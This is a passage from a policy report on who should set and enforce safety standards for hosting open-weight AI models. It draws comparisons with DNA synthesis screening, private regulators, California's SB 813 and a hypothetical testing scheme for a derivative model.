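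The benefit of removing a model also depends on the type of harm. Suppose 10,000 people download a model each month, and only 500 still find it after hosts remove it. If people use the model to make fake nude images from photographs, removal would probably prevent most of the harm, because most of it comes from large numbers of ordinary users. If the model helps people make biological weapons, the remaining 500 may include the most determined attackers, so the risk could fall by much less than 95%. Removal might still stop an attacker with little technical skill, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model before its first release.

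Hosts and researchers could gather better evidence with little effort. Because hosts will not all remove a model at the same moment, researchers could check whether downloads rise on the slower hosts when a faster one removes it. Hosts could also publish how many re-uploads they catch using fingerprints and how often people still search for the model by name.

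## Dividing the work between several standard setters

Blocking Heron involved four jobs. Someone chose the acceptable level of risk, someone turned that level into a test, a laboratory ran the test, and hosts and regulators enforced the result. One body could do all four jobs, or several could divide them.

Drink-driving laws already divide the work in this way. Politicians, not the engineers who design breathalysers, set the alcohol limit, and they can change it without knowing how the devices work. In 2014 Scotland lowered its limit from 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, while England kept 80. The change required no new way of measuring alcohol, and the police and courts carried on as before.

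### What each standard setter does well

| | Governments | Industry bodies | Standards organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Strong: they can punish hosts, and voters can replace elected ones | Weak: a host can refuse to join | Weak alone: a law or contract has to require the standard |
| **Expertise** | Medium: their institutes test models and can use secret intelligence, but they know little about daily moderation | Strong: members build, test and moderate models | Medium: they know how to make tests repeatable, but few committee members have run a worst-case test |
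| **Speed** | Mixed: a law takes years, but an agency can revise a test in months | Strong if members agree: they can change a rule in weeks | Weak: an ISO standard usually takes about three years |
| **Independence** | Medium: they don't sell models, but may favour national companies | Weak: members profit from the models they judge | Medium: countries vote, but company employees fill many committee seats |
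| **Reach** | Medium: they bind every host at home but few abroad | Medium: they cross borders but cover only members | Strong on paper: any country can adopt the standard, but few have to |

These ratings are rough, but others share the concerns about speed and reach. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), says the process for creating formal standards "needs to be much faster". CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes a "cacophony" of separate efforts by the G7, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations.

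None of the three standard setters is strong in every quality, but each job needs only some of them. Choosing the risk level requires authority above all, and legislators can ask experts for advice. Writing the test requires expertise and speed. The laboratory that runs the test must be independent of the model's developer. Enforcement requires both authority and reach, and none of the three fully combines them, so governments would have to enforce the same result in their own countries.

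### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA manufacturers have worked under rules from several standard setters for more than 15 years. These companies make DNA from the genetic sequences researchers send them, then ship it. Since someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus, the company has to decide whether to fill each order, much as a host decides whether to carry a model. All three kinds of standard setter have written rules for this decision.

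| Rule | What a supplier does | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body founded in 2009 | Compares orders with known pathogens, has a person review the matches, and checks the customer | Members |
| US government framework, 2024 | Looks for sequences whose best match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, using tools of its own choice, and checks the customer | Suppliers to federally funded researchers |
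| ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Meets quality requirements for synthetic genes and screens orders and customers | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Sends orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) to a government-verified screener, and checks the customer | Suppliers to federally funded researchers, in stages until October 2027 |

Industry and government disagreed early on about how to screen DNA orders. Guidance from the US health department in 2010 used a "Best Match" rule, which considers only the known sequence most similar to the order. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, members of an industry consortium instead had a person assess the complete list of matches. The government's rule was easier to apply consistently, but it would pass an order that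 most resembled a harmless microbe even if a dangerous virus was a close second. A consortium reviewer might stop that order. The 2024 framework still used best matches, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

The government also kept changing its position. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how voluntary guidance became a condition of federal funding, until a presidential order canceled that requirement in mid-2025. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether they had done so. The White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. In the meantime, the consortium's members could keep using their own protocol, which is a practical advantage of having more than one standard setter.

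The new U.S. DNA screening policy gives each job to a named body. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and try to trick screeners and suppliers into approving bad orders. Verified screeners will check the orders and report suspicious ones to authorities such as the FBI. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers who buy from anyone else can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

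Under the 2024 framework, suppliers declared their own compliance. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that this permitted "dangerous gaps" and called for outside audits and realistic tests.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) had already run one such test, reported in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*. They used simple tricks to disguise fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them. The result shows that suppliers can be very consistent and still wrong, although selling the fragments was legal and disguised orders are harder to catch than ordinary ones. A standard for hosts should therefore measure accuracy as well as agreement.

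NIST has also tested whether screening tools perform alike by sending their makers sets of sequences without the answers. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on hosting services. Researchers could upload the same 100 harmless test models, some with alarming descriptions, to Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and compare the services' decisions.

The new policy still has large gaps. It doesn't cover private buyers, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's warning that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for laboratory DNA printers apply only to new machines.

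DNA manufacturers want a law that covers every buyer. Their leaders signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A careful supplier pays for checks that its competitors can skip, so it gains if all of them must follow the same rule. Careful hosts would gain in the same way. NTI wants legislators to combine two DNA screening bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law covering all suppliers.

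In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that US screening rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. Hopkins recommends aligning the rules with ISO standards and enforcing them through federal purchasing, but warns that the industry could capture its regulators.

### Where the comparison with models fails

A DNA supplier can quickly and cheaply check an order against a list of dangerous sequences. Nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights, so no such list exists for models, and a worst-case test can cost $1 million.

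A DNA supplier also makes each order separately and knows where the order is going, so it can refuse a suspicious customer and still serve everyone else. A host that doesn't gate a model offers the same file to everyone and may know nothing about the people who download it. Copying DNA also takes equipment and some skill, whereas anyone can copy a model file.

A safety standard that covered 80% of hosts would achieve less than one that covered 80% of DNA suppliers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and wants criminals to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. An attacker who guesses wrong risks being reported to the police. A host's catalogue is public, however, so anyone can use a search engine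 to find a host that carries a forbidden model.

Federal money also gives a government less influence over hosts than over DNA sellers. Government grants pay for a lot of DNA, but researchers download most open-weight models for free. A government could forbid its grantees to use hosts that ignore a safety standard, but this would have little effect on a site like Civitai, whose users mostly make pictures for themselves.

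The DNA rules are still a useful model for biological risks, where governments broadly agree about the danger, but they are less useful for sexual deepfakes or political satire, where laws differ.

### Safety institutes as temporary standard setters

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants government safety institutes to start setting standards now. In its proposal, Özcan and colleagues say that formal global standards such as ISO certification would be ideal but are too slow for AI. Institutes such as AISI would lead the work on risk thresholds, design tests with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and publish their test methods. The institutes could also work with intelligence agencies and turn secret findings into guidance that does not reveal dangerous details.

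The results would determine how widely a developer could share its model. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific benefits, its developer would offer it only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. A host could provide this restricted access, but someone would have to check the researchers' credentials. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

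The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* recommends setting interim limits by expert consensus where experimental data is scarce, as regulators have done in radiology and food safety. This is better than waiting for perfect data, but hosts would need to know when to expect the limits to be revised.

Safety institutes could move quickly because they already test models, but their priorities differ. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Singapore's institute seemed to focus on particular applications, while the American institute's future was uncertain. If two institutes published different thresholds for the same danger, hosts would again have to choose which to follow. CFG hopes that international cooperation between the institutes will prevent this.

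Because the institutes lack a public mandate, legislators could make an institute's threshold expire after 18 months unless they approve it. Hosts would get a common limit quickly, and elected representatives would have the final say.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes regulation must achieve and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would design their own methods and compete for customers, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

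Suppose the government required that no more than 1 in 1,000 image editors on a host undress people in photographs. Hugging Face might hire a regulator that tests editors every month, while Civitai hires one that filters what they produce. Officials could sample the editors on both sites to see which method worked. Competition between regulators might produce cheaper and better checks than a government agency would design.

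This would work much worse for biological weapons. A private regulator could be careless for ten years without an attack happening, so the government couldn't judge it by outcomes. Officials would have to examine its tests directly, which would require much of the expertise the government had hoped to get from the private regulator. Private regulators with different methods would also disagree about borderline models unless the government required a common test.

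### Independent verification organisations in state law

California considered a related scheme before adopting a much weaker one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill.

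The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't contain this presumption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria and procedures for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so California had no designated organisations in December 2026. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

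An earlier version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have helped hosts by having a state commission write the standards for auditors to use. Legislators dropped that provision. Under the final law, each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for designation, so two designated organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

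The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether such organisations would be feasible. At the federal level, Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) records that June's draft of the Great American AI Act would have required verification organisations to hold a licence. The draft's successor, FRONTIER, also relies on these organisations, as does MONITOR, but Congress has passed neither.

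### An anonymous derivative in a hybrid scheme

Suppose an anonymous user uploads a model called Wren Unlocked. The uploader describes it as based on Wren, a well-known open-weight model, with the refusals removed and "better laboratory skills". Legislators have set a maximum level of biological risk, and a safety institute has translated that level into a maximum score of 54% on a biology test. A standards organisation has written the test method.

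| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the parent | Host | Its software confirms that the weights match Wren's |
| 2. Look up earlier results | Host | The shared register shows that Wren scored 46% in a worst-case test and passed |
| 3. Check for new training | Host | The page advertises new skills, so Wren's pass doesn't carry over. The host keeps the model offline and asks for details, but the uploader doesn't reply |
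| 4. Run a quick test | Host | It uses a short test that an industry body keeps up to date. The model scores 52%, close enough to the limit to need a full test |
| 5. Run the full test | Accredited laboratory | The register's operator picks the laboratory and pays it from a levy on large hosts and developers. The model scores 58% |
| 6. Make the decision | Government regulator | It checks that the laboratory followed the method, then adds the model to the register |
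| 7. Block the model | Every host | Each host stops downloads of any copies within 24 hours |
| 8. Enforce the decision | Government regulator | It fines a host that ignored the notice |
| 9. Hear an appeal | Regulator, then a court | The uploader can ask for a test by a second laboratory without revealing their name publicly |

This division of work spared the host from deciding how much biological risk the public should bear, and the legislators from examining Wren Unlocked. If the uploader had removed Wren's refusals and changed nothing else, Wren's pass would have applied to Wren Unlocked too, and the biology check would have ended at step 2.

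Refusing the model at step 3, when the uploader failed to reply, would save the host money, but other hosts would then have no test result to rely on, and the uploader could post the model elsewhere with a less revealing description. However, one person could exhaust the testing budget by uploading hundreds of slightly different models, so the scheme should limit how many free tests an anonymous account can trigger and let hosts refuse models beyond that limit.

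The scheme would stop the major hosts from distributing Wren Unlocked before they knew what it could do. The uploader could still share the model over BitTorrent and would go unpunished, because nobody can identify them.

### Whether divided work blurs responsibility

When several bodies share a decision, each can blame the others. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed both the company and the regulator. If a laboratory wrongly passed Wren Unlocked and someone then used the model in an attack, the host could say it trusted the laboratory, and the laboratory could say it followed the standard.

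Dividing the work clearly between standard setters can make a mistake easier to trace. If a second laboratory gives the same file a very different score, the first probably made an error. If both laboratories agree but the model turns out to be far more useful to attackers than its score suggested, the test is at fault. If the test worked and the public still finds the harm intolerable, legislators chose the wrong limit. Outsiders can't tell these mistakes apart when one company makes the whole decision through a "holistic process", as OpenAI did with its open-weight model.

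The objection is stronger when two bodies each leave a job to the other. A host might assume that a laboratory had tested a model, while the laboratory was waiting for the host to send it. The law should therefore make one regulator responsible for the whole scheme and specify what happens to a model that nobody has tested. For example, a host could keep an untested model offline if its parent model scored close to the limit, and publish it otherwise.

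Each handover also takes time. If five handovers took three days each, a harmless model could be offline for 15 days. Deadlines for each step would help, as would sending only a small share of models beyond the quick test.

### Whether private verifiers would compete by being lenient

California's law bars payments that depend on the verifier's result, but developers can still choose and pay a lenient verifier. Anthropic's draft bill has the same weakness.

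An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

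Testing AI models is different from measuring smoke. The researchers also made three changes at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. But the register's operator could easily copy all three by assigning laboratories at random, paying them from the levy and having a government institute repeat some of their tests.

Retesting a small share of models would probably catch a laboratory that often passes models it should fail. Suppose a laboratory wrongly passes 20 models a year, and the institute retests a random 10% of all the models the laboratory passes. If a retest always reveals a wrong pass, the institute has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing all 20, and so about an 88% chance of catching the laboratory within a year. If the laboratory wrongly passed only one model, the chance of catching it would be just 10%, so the most dangerous models should always get a second test.

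Random assignment would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but laboratories could still compete for a place in the scheme. For example, the institute could mix models whose dangerous abilities it already knew into the laboratories' normal work, and give more tests to those that found the abilities most reliably and cheaply. Laboratories would then earn more by being accurate than by pleasing developers.
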